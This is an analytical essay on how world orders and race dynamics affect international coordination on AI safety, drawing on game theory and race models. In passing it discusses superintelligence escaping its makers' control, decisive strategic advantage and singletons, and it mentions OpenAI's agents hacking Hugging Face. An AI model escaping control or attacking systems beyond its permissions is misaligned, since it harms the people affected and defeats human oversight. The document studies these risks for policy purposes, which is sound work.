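# Multipolar, unipolar and federal world orders: which make coordination on AI safety easier

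## The three world orders and what coordination on AI safety requires

A world order is the arrangement of power among states. In a multipolar order, several rival states hold power; in a unipolar order, one state dominates; and in a federal order, a world federation makes and enforces law for its members. AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing grave harm through misuse or loss of human control. The world order matters for this work because a dangerous system built in one country can hurt people in all the others. Most of the companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) are American or Chinese, and no government can give orders to both groups.

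### Poles, hegemons and federations

Scholars of international relations describe orders by counting poles. A pole is a state, or a tightly bound bloc, powerful enough that no other can dictate to it. A multipolar order has three or more poles and no authority above them. The best-known case is Europe just before the First World War. A bipolar order has two poles and also lacks a higher authority, as in the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. In a unipolar order, one state, the hegemon, is far more powerful than any other but does not legally rule them. The United States held that position after the Soviet collapse of 1991, and Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in their *Introduction* to a volume on unipolarity, called it "unprecedented in the modern era".

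Counting poles is hard. Some studies add up military strength, industry, wealth and population, and call a system unipolar when one state holds half the total, or bipolar when two hold half between them. Most studies rely on judgement instead, and judgements differ. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, mentions three analyses of 1919 that reached three different verdicts, one of them unipolar.

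In a world federation, states would keep control of their internal affairs while a common authority made and enforced law on specified matters. None has ever existed. The closest attempts, the League of Nations and the United Nations, fall well short because neither could tax anyone or compel a great power. Federal countries such as Switzerland and the United States show how the division of powers works inside one nation, but no one knows whether it would work among members with nuclear weapons.

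A hegemon differs from a world government in that other states keep the legal right to refuse its demands, and often the practical means. It can only pay them, threaten them or cut them off. Even when its lead was greatest, the United States could not levy a tax in France or redraw China's borders, and it failed to achieve its aims by force in Afghanistan and Iraq, against far smaller opponents.

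*What is a Singleton?*, a 2005 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a term that cuts across all of these types. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field) could be a singleton. Bostrom also included the possibility of a moral code so widely shared and well enforced that everyone found it in their interest to follow it. By this definition, a hegemon is not a singleton as long as other states can arm against it, but it would become one if it could stop them from ever catching up. A federation is a singleton only if it can enforce its rules against its strongest member. Singletons can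 all solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but Bostrom warned that if a singleton goes bad, no healthier rival is left to overtake it or shelter its refugees.

Scholars have long disagreed about which world order is the most peaceful. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, thought two poles were safest because they leave less room for misjudgement. Karl Deutsch and David Singer thought arms races were less likely to end in war when there are many poles. William Wohlforth, as Lind (2024) recounts in *Back to Bipolarity*, favoured a single pole because no state would misjudge who would win a war. History cannot settle the question because nearly every system on record was multipolar, and the Cold War, the case everyone relies on, was also the first great rivalry in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center regards those weapons as a giant confounding variable,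 which seems right. These arguments also concern war, and an order that keeps the peace could still be poor at getting anyone to test AI systems properly.

### Three uses of the word "multipolar"

Writers on AI use "multipolar" for at least three different situations: many powerful states, many companies developing frontier AI, or many powerful AI systems acting at once. The number of each can vary independently. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Each country is still one pole in the first sense, because it has one government that could in principle license or halt every developer on its soil. A single company can also run many copies of one model. A world federation could contain hundreds of developers and billions of AI agents, while a world of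 five hostile great powers could have only one state laboratory in each.

A world order is an order among states, because states sign treaties and command inspectors and armies. "Multipolar" here therefore describes states rather than AI developers. The number of developers also matters to safety, since a government can supervise three companies more easily than dozens.

### Two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of why rivals fail to cooperate. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to restrain their AI development for safety or to race. In the tables below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst, and A's number comes first.

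In the prisoner's dilemma, each state most wants to race while the other holds back:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by showing restraint. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each. Trust does not help, because a state that was certain of the other's restraint would still do better by racing. Coordination requires changing the payoffs, for example by penalizing racing.

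The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The table is the same as the last one, except that the 3s and 4s are swapped.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now a state that is sure the other will restrain itself wants to do the same. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing, since neither state wants to be the only one to stop. Each state's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will restrain. Suppose the numbers measure how much A values each outcome, rather than only ranking them, and let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will restrain. Then restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one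 half. If restraining alone is much worse, say −7 instead of 1, A needs to be more than 90% sure that B will restrain. So two governments can both prefer a safe outcome and still race, if each thinks that falling behind would be a catastrophe.

Whether AI safety resembles a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what a government believes it would get by winning the race. If it believes the winner would keep the technology under control and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, then racing alone looks like the best outcome and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals who face the same dilemma year after year can often sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later, but that threat is weak here because a state that has lost for good cannot retaliate. If the government believes that a hastily built superintelligence would probably escape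 its makers' control and harm the winner along with everyone else, the game is a stag hunt.

Public statements reveal little about which game the two countries are in. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects will otherwise pull ahead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that every month counted with the United States "only six to nine months ahead of China", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Both men fear that their side would be the only one to stop, which is the worst outcome in both tables, so their statements fit either game. The games differ in what Washington would do if it knew for certain that Beijing had stopped. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* offers a hint. Qian asked people in Washington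 how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. Nobody had a clear figure, and Qian inferred from the policies on offer that the answer was "the larger, the better". That sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma, though a few conversations in Washington are weak evidence. Convincing proof that a hastily built system would turn on its owner would also make winning alone less valuable, and could turn one game into the other.

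### Five tasks

Coordination on AI safety breaks down into five jobs, and a world order can be good at some and bad at others.

The most basic requirement is to restrain the race, so that a developer or a state can take more care without losing its security. States then have to agree on who limits what. Even starting talks takes effort. *A bipolar world is taking shape* (Tan, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping, on a visit to Washington in September 2026 that also produced a US-China dialogue on AI, proposed regular military talks and stronger arrangements for crisis communication. Parties to an agreement also need monitoring to verify that the others comply. For AI, much of the discussion concerns compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which companies train and run their systems. In a stag hunt, good monitoring may be nearly enough, because it assures states that others are complying.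 In a prisoner's dilemma, states also need enforcement, so that a state that breaches the agreement loses more than it gains.

The remaining task is to share standards for tests, safeguards and accident reporting. Two problems make this difficult, and they may need different remedies. One is free-riding, where a state benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. The other is the weakest-link problem, where everyone's safety depends on the least careful state, so nine careful states gain little if the tenth releases a dangerous system. Unlike a free-rider, a weak link may lack the skill or money to do better, and sanctions won't fix that.

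### How many poles there are now

Scholars disagree about which order the world has now. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argue that the United States has lost some of its dominance over twenty years but remains safely on top. They give three reasons: only the United States and China are plausible great powers on overall capabilities; China is not a peer because of American technology and the barriers to matching it; and other states do not arm or form alliances against the United States in ways that constrain it, though one would expect them to in a multipolar world.

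*The End of the American Era*, a reply in *Foreign Affairs*, disputes the standard used to count poles, arguing that a pole has never had to equal the strongest state. Austria-Hungary was technologically backward in 1914 and still counted as a pole, and the Soviet Union never matched American technology overall. A great power needs enough "good enough" material to influence major decisions and put up a fight. The reply also finds plenty of balancing in Washington's own conduct. Officials complain that they can no longer meet commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, and they court India and Japan as partners against China.

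Lind based her method on this objection. She took an agreed list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 and worked out how much economic and military capability a country had needed to qualify. Great powers often had only a quarter or a third of the leader's GDP, and the Soviet Union at its peak had about 44% of America's. China exceeds the Soviet peak on most of her measures. Japan and Germany have large enough economies but seem unlikely to build the militaries they would need, while India and Russia come close on economic size but fall far below the threshold for military spending. She concludes that there are two great powers, the United States and China, and later made the same case to a wider readership in *The Multipolar Mirage* (Lind, 2025).

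Those who see the world as multipolar point to how much of it lies outside the American and Chinese camps. The Stimson Center cites a calculation by Mark Leonard that the American and communist blocs together produced 88% of world GDP in 1950, while the United States, China and their allies now produce 57%. It calls the result "unbalanced multipolarity", with two leading states and a group of capable ones behind them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *End of Unipolarity or Dawn of a More Turbulent Global Order?* (2026) likewise points to Russia, India and the European Union as well as China. The unipolar view still has defenders. C. Raja Mohan published the essay "The Multipolar Delusion" in February 2026, which Fair Observer's *Is the Deep State Really That Fearful of Multipolarity?* (2026) treats as a provocation against nearly all serious opinion.

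Much of the debate over how many poles the world has is about definitions. For AI safety, the useful test is whether a state can refuse an agreement, and China can. An agreement that China rejects will not bind Chinese developers, however large the US lead in military or financial power. The case against strict unipolarity therefore seems strong for AI safety, but it is much less clear whether there is a third pole.

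### The distance between the United States and China in AI

The United States and China are well ahead of every other country in frontier AI, and the United States leads China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts the recent lag at six and a half months.

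The gap looks very small on other measures. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart (Caixin Global, 2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% difference on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks, down from about 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months.

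These figures conflict less than they seem to. A percentage is the distance between two scores on one test, and that distance can't be large when the leaders already score above 80 out of 100. A lag in months is a better guide for coordination because it shows roughly how long the leader could pause before a rival caught up. According to 80,000 Hours, China should be about 13 months behind on computing power alone, but the measured lag is six and a half months. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation, which means training a model on the recorded answers of a stronger one, closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models. That would account for about the whole difference. If so, a pause by American companies would presumably slow their Chinese imitators as well, giving the leader somewhat more time than the measured lag suggests.

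### Who controls the chips

The supply of AI chips is more lopsided than that of models. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design the leading chips, and Huawei is China's main designer. Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and others. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China also cannot make enough fast memory, and US rules have banned its sale there since December 2024. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026.

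According to 80,000 Hours, the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. That figure must include chips that American companies design and Taiwan makes. The United States has only about 16 times as much computing power available to use, because Chinese firms buy American chips legally, smuggle some, and rent many more in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips.

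US export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are about as close to unipolar as anything in AI gets, but even here the hegemon depends on other governments. The United States does not own ASML or TSMC, and it needs the Dutch government to refuse export licences and Malaysia to watch its ports. When it threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

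The order can look even more unipolar to the middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight but less AI capability than the two leaders. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off all foreign access to its most capable models and barred OpenAI from releasing a new one to the public, then lifted both restrictions. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) sees the episode as a reminder of how much the rest of the world depends on decisions in Washington. That dependence is one reason for the talk of middle-power coalitions.

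The number of poles changes again outside AI. In trade, the European Union is a pole by almost any definition, and it has regulatory power over technical standards far beyond its borders. The United States and Russia have the two largest nuclear arsenals, China's is growing, and India has a strong one, although neither Russia nor India builds frontier AI. An agreement to limit the training of the largest models might therefore need only two signatories at first. If they meant to enforce it by closing markets, they would want the EU to join as well, and if enforcement came to military threats, they would have to consider Russia.

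## How the number of rivals affects risk-taking

Theorists use race models to study what happens when there is no agreement on AI safety and each rival decides alone how careful to be. In these models, competitors can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Nobody can check the models against a real race to superintelligence, so they mainly show which assumptions lead to which results.

### A race in which care costs speed

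*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team.

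A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, enough for even the weakest team to catch a fully careful leader when μ is 1. When μ is 5, cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

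Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, which is the chance that its own hasty AI would work. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. So the runner-up stays behind as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

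The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still wins the race, which is *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead Δ is larger than the enmity *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.4.

The number of teams does not appear in that formula, but it affects safety because the lead tends to be smaller when more teams compete. If μ is 1, the teams' capabilities are *n* random points on a line from 0 to 1, which they divide into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length. The lead is the piece between the top two points, so it averages 1/(*n* + 1). With enmity of 1, safety equals the lead, so safety averages 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five. The chance of disaster is then 67% with two teams and 83% with five, which matches the paper's general formula. A team with no rivals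 would take full precautions.

In this model, a third power matters only if it gets close to second place. Ten more states could start AI programmes without changing the leader's behaviour, as long as they all stayed well behind the runner-up. Even when teams are equal, each additional one lowers safety by less. Going from two teams to three lowers average safety from 0.33 to 0.25, but going from nine to ten lowers it only from 0.10 to 0.09. Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. Five teams with enmity of 0.5 have a 67% chance of disaster, the same as two teams with enmity of 1, so a multipolar world with moderate enmity could be about as safe as a bipolar one with high enmity.

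### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. The last case can arise because a laboratory may know its budget and staff without knowing which line of research will work. The table uses their formulas to give the chance of disaster in two examples. In one, recklessness can easily decide the race and the teams are bitter enemies. In the other, skill matters much more and enmity is moderate.

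| What each team knows | μ = 1, *e* = 1: two teams | μ = 1, *e* = 1: five teams | μ = 5, *e* = 0.5: two teams | μ = 5, *e* = 0.5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Ignorance is safest in both examples, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this is true in general. They called the knowledge an information hazard, because the teams would be better off without it.

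The figures of 3% and 1% are an exception to the usual pattern because the extra teams lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones cut corners. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with more teams. At enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ is above about 3.8.

This is a weak argument for having more poles. Where five teams become safer than two, the chance of disaster is already down to about 5%, so extra rivals help only in a race that is already fairly safe. They also help only if rivals cannot see each other's progress. American and Chinese developers publish models that anyone can test, and outsiders estimate the gap between them in months. Their race looks more like the bottom row of the table, where adding teams increases the danger, though companies may be further ahead in private than their published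 models suggest.

### Luck and desperate laggards

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores, state 1 wins with probability

exp(*m* *k*₁) / (exp(*m* *k*₁) + exp(*m* *k*₂)).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 10. When *m* is low, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so both states tend to be careful. Races with a high *m* are usually more dangerous.

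Luck also affects whether states' knowledge of each other's capabilities makes the race safer. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, which makes the race safer, while a state that learns it is close may drop its precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, this knowledge made the race safer when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the first effect. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. If Washington had known the real numbers, it might have felt much less pressure. Work on the atomic bomb shows how a race can become more decisive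 over time. When nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need, American, German and Soviet scientists published their results on fission in open journals. Once success looked likely, the Americans kept their work secret, and they went ahead with the Trinity test of July 1945 although some of the physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. These cases were chosen to fit the model, so they don't test it, but they do suggest that the last stretch of an AI race could be more reckless than the first.

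The loser can cause a disaster too, for instance while testing its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the more the loser's conduct matters, the less careful both sides become, because each controls less of the total risk. They studied only two states, but the same reasoning suggests that ten would be even less careful. AI can do damage before anyone has won. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the investigations of how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer.

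A race can be more dangerous when one rival is slightly behind than when the rivals are level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy its most powerful version of a technology, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. They compare the states to runners near the finish. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, and runners who are neck and neck may not risk being caught cheating. The greater worry is a runner slightly behind who can still win, but only by taking a short cut.

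Whether the race gets safer when a laggard catches up depends on the laggard's enmity, or how much it hates to lose, and on how well its crude version works. If both are high, the laggard gambles while it is behind, and catching up makes the race safer because it can then get the same performance at less risk. If either is low, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Similarly, with three states, three equals are safest when both factors are high, and one leader with two laggards is safest when either factor is fairly low. In between, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard, roughly the situation if a third power joined the United States and China from behind.

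Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk of disaster. In one of their examples, enmity between two states is fairly low, and a state's most powerful version of the technology has a bit more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster. That is enough to deter both states from using it. If researchers bring the figure down to 16%, both states use that version at every stage and the total risk goes up. Safety research avoids this problem only when it reduces the danger enough, or when the states would have used the dangerous version anyway.

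There is a little evidence that people become reckless when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. People in a laboratory game are a poor stand-in for governments, which have intelligence services and years to think. Still, the result fits the idea that laggards take risks out of desperation, and it counts against the view that only leaders need to be restrained.

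### The unilateralist's curse

More actors can mean more danger even if none of them wants to beat the others, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several states can each build a system that is too dangerous to switch on, and all of them want to avoid a disaster. Each state studies the system separately and has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If any one of them switches it on, all of them suffer, so the most optimistic state in effect decides for the rest.

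If each of *n* states independently has a 5% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is about 10% for two states, 23% for five and 40% for ten. To keep the total at 10% with ten states, each would have to cut its own chance to about 1%.

A vote would reduce the risk far more. If ten states had to approve the system by majority, at least six would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about three in a million. This supports a federation only if two conditions hold. The federation must be able to stop a member that lost the vote, and the errors must be independent, which they wouldn't be if all ten states relied on the same flawed safety test. If every state always made the same mistake together, the chance of disaster would be 5% with one state, ten separate states or a vote. It is hard to think of a realistic case in which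 adding states that act separately would make this kind of mistake less likely.

Only actors who can build the dangerous system count towards the risk. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that does most mental work as well as the most competent people). If each project had an independent 5% chance of a fatal error, the chance of at least one would be over 97%, but few of the projects had any prospect of succeeding. More actors could build such systems if they became cheap to build, and Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will make it possible to build them on widely available hardware.

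Having more actors also makes it more likely that someone solves the control problem. If each of ten states has a 5% chance of finding out how to keep superintelligence under control, there is a 40% chance that at least one does, and it would have good reason to tell the others. Whether more actors are better on balance depends on whether someone finds the solution before someone else makes the mistake.

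### How much the winner gets

All these models assume a race with an end point and a prize for the winner. In the most extreme version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first state to build AGI ends the sovereignty of the second. If a state sees coming second as infinitely bad, it will judge that no precaution is worth the delay.

Others doubt that the prize would be so large. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Espionage could also wipe out a lead soon after a state gains it. Rendall and colleagues consider it a key question whether the winner could turn its lead into a decisive advantage. They cite a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon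 that analyses the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller prize means lower enmity. If a state's nuclear weapons would keep it safe even if it came second, its enmity might be 0.2 instead of 1. A leader with a lead of 0.2 could then take full precautions instead of settling for a safety level of 0.2. This makes the size of the prize at least as important as the number of poles. Enmity could also be higher than the models allow. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a state would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and Stafford and colleagues also assume that a disaster is worse than a rival's victory. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might reason as some did in the Cold War, when the slogan was "Better dead than Red".

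The risk of a severe enough disaster can also stop the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard to find how costly a loss of control must be before each prefers to pause. That threshold depends on the gap between them. In some cases both would rather pause than race but fear that the other will take advantage, much as in the stag hunt. In others the frontrunner is willing to pause, but the laggard still sees a chance to catch up. This second case cannot appear in a model that gives both sides the same payoffs, and it may be the hardest for diplomacy, because the laggard has to be persuaded and has the most to gain from refusing.

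The models also assume that safety measures always slow development. In a LessWrong forum thread on the Armstrong paper, listed under *ai arms race*, a commenter objected that teams may need some kinds of safety to make their AI effective at all. The objection seems right for ordinary reliability, since customers and militaries both want systems that follow instructions. It is less convincing for precautions against rare disasters, such as months of extra testing before a release.

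### Companies inside one country

Armstrong and colleagues wrote about development teams, but most readers have applied their model to states. The difference matters for unipolarity because a hegemon can contain several rival teams. In the model, a hegemon that is a single team with no serious rival is perfectly safe. But the United States has about three leading frontier developers. If they were bitter rivals of equal standing, their average safety would be 0.25, lower than the 0.33 of a bipolar world with one state laboratory on each side.

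Companies probably have less to fear from losing than states do, since a firm that comes second loses money and staff but not its sovereignty. In the model, three companies with enmity of 0.5 have a 53% chance of disaster, compared with 67% for two states with enmity of 1, but this is still far riskier than a lone team. Most of the real-world evidence of haste also comes from companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Much of that commercial pressure would remain even without competition from China.

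A hegemon's government could license all its AI companies, tax risky development or merge the companies into one project. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Naudé and Dimitri of a race within one country, in which taxes and public purchasing could encourage cooperation. No one can impose such measures on rival great powers. But the government has to be willing to use this authority, and critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, say that rules would let competitors catch up. A larger American lead would weaken that argument. It would also give American companies more time to work on safety, which is the usual reason given for winning first, but nothing in the models guarantees that they would use it that way.

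### Whether China is racing

The models are based on the assumption that the rivals are racing, but whether the United States and China are doing so is disputed. American politicians and executives often talk as if it were obvious that they are. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins.

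Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and in public China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from an exaggerated threat. Even the US government has been inconsistent, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the two countries were racing for world domination.

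There is some evidence on the other side. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Chinese companies also compete hard for chips and customers, though they could do so without their government planning to be the first to build superintelligence. Public statements reveal little about secret programmes, and a state that is behind has good reason to sound relaxed. On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh seems more likely to be right that China has not been racing to build superintelligence, but Beijing could quickly change its mind. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could itself persuade China to join one.

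The dispute matters because, in the derivation above, the leader's safety depends on whether the *runner-up* is tempted to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but if the two sides differ, the *e* in Δ/*e* is the runner-up's. Suppose the United States leads by 0.2. If China's enmity is 1, the highest safety level the United States can choose without tempting China to overtake is 0.2. If China's enmity is 0.25, that level rises to 0.8, however badly Americans want to win.

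Washington could overestimate or underestimate China's desperation. If it thinks China is desperate when China is not, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and needlessly accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If it thinks China is relaxed when China is desperate, it chooses 0.8 and China overtakes it with a safety level just below 0.6, so the chance of disaster is about 40%. A bystander in Brazil or Kenya would much prefer the second mistake. An American president who thought a Chinese victory was as bad as a disaster would prefer the first, because it leaves a 20% chance of winning safely.

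## How agreements are reached under each order

Rivals can escape these races if they agree on limits and keep to them. Since the 1970s, scholars of international relations have argued about whether states need a dominant power to reach such agreements. Most of these scholars had trade and finance in mind, and some of their reasoning does not apply to AI.

### Hegemonic stability theory

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger started the debate with *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), a study of why the slump of 1929 was so deep and long. He concluded that the world economy needs one country to steady it in a crisis by buying other countries' unsold goods, lending abroad and rescuing banks. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States, which could, was unwilling and raised its tariffs in 1930. Every country gains from a stable world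 economy, including those that do nothing for it, so the smaller ones had little reason to step in.

Robert Gilpin described a less generous hegemon in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). It writes rules that suit itself and makes weaker states obey them and share the cost. As rivals grow and order becomes more expensive to maintain, the hegemon struggles to enforce its rules, and in Gilpin's account a great war usually decides who writes the next ones. Both accounts belong to hegemonic stability theory, the claim that cooperation thrives under a hegemon and decays as the hegemon declines. If the theory holds for AI safety, a multipolar world has poor prospects for cooperating on it.

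Robert Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that the institutions Washington had built for trade and finance survived even though the American share of the world economy had shrunk since the 1950s. He thought governments kept them because institutions are much harder to create than to maintain. Institutions let members see what the others are doing, and members meet so often that a government that breaks one agreement has a harder time getting the next. On this view, a hegemon matters most when institutions are being created. That is a problem for coordination on AI, because the United States has not yet built many institutions that could outlast its lead.

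Duncan Snidal challenged the theory's logic in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). A hegemon can withhold many of the benefits it provides, such as access to its market, from states that contribute nothing. A few large states can also do a hegemon's job together, since each is big enough to notice the effect of its own contribution. Snidal thought a hegemon's decline could even increase cooperation, because the states just below it could no longer leave everything to the leader.

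### An example with ten states

Suppose ten equal states can each restrain their AI development. A state that does so loses 3 units, but its restraint makes the world safer, which gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1 unit. A state that restrains alone therefore has a net loss of 2. If *k* states restrain, each of them has a net gain of *k* − 3, and each of the others gains *k*.

| States that restrain | Gain to each of them | Gain to each of the others |
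|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | – |

Four cooperating states each gain 1 even if the other six free-ride, so a small group can cooperate without a hegemon. The group can also be stable. If one of the four quits, the other three only break even and have no reason to continue, which leaves the quitter with 0 instead of 1. A group of five is less stable, because a member that quits gets 4 instead of 2 while the remaining four still gain enough to continue. Groups like this tend to shrink to the smallest size at which members still gain. This leaves most of the possible benefit unclaimed, since the ten states together gain 28 when four cooperate and 70 when all ten do.

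Now suppose one state is so large that it captures 5 of the 10 units of benefit from each act of restraint. It gives up 3 units to act, for a net gain of 2, so it acts alone and without a treaty. The other states enjoy the remaining 5 units without contributing. This state is Kindleberger's hegemon, and it stops exercising restraint if its share of the benefit falls below 3 units.

Snidal's argument begins at that point. If the old hegemon's share falls to 2.5 and a rival's rises to 2.5, neither will act alone, because it would lose 0.5. If both act, each contributes 3 and receives 5, a net gain of 2. Each would rather let the other do all the work and receive 2.5 without contributing, but the other would then be losing and would stop. Two powers can therefore replace one, but unlike a lone hegemon, they have to negotiate and monitor each other.

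A federation could do better than either. If six of the ten states voted for restraint and the law bound all ten, every state would gain 7. The difficulty would then lie in forming the federation, because states that expected to lose such votes might never join.

The example assumes that every state loses the same amount through restraint, but with AI a leader may have more to lose than the rest. A government that slows its own AI companies gives up some of the lead that makes it a hegemon. If it loses 6 through restraint instead of 3, it will not act, even with half of the benefit. Kindleberger's hegemon seldom had this worry, because lending to a country in a banking panic did not put Britain's position at risk, or at least not quickly.

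### When the least careful state decides

The small-group result also depends on each state's restraint doing some good by itself, which it may not do in a weakest-link problem. Suppose any one of the ten states could cause a disaster for all of them. A state that restrains itself still loses 3, but each state now gains 10 if all ten restrain themselves and nothing otherwise. Full cooperation still leaves each state with a net gain of 7. But if only four states cooperate, or even nine, each of them loses 3. A hegemon that acts alone also loses 3, and its size helps only if it can use it to get the others to cooperate.

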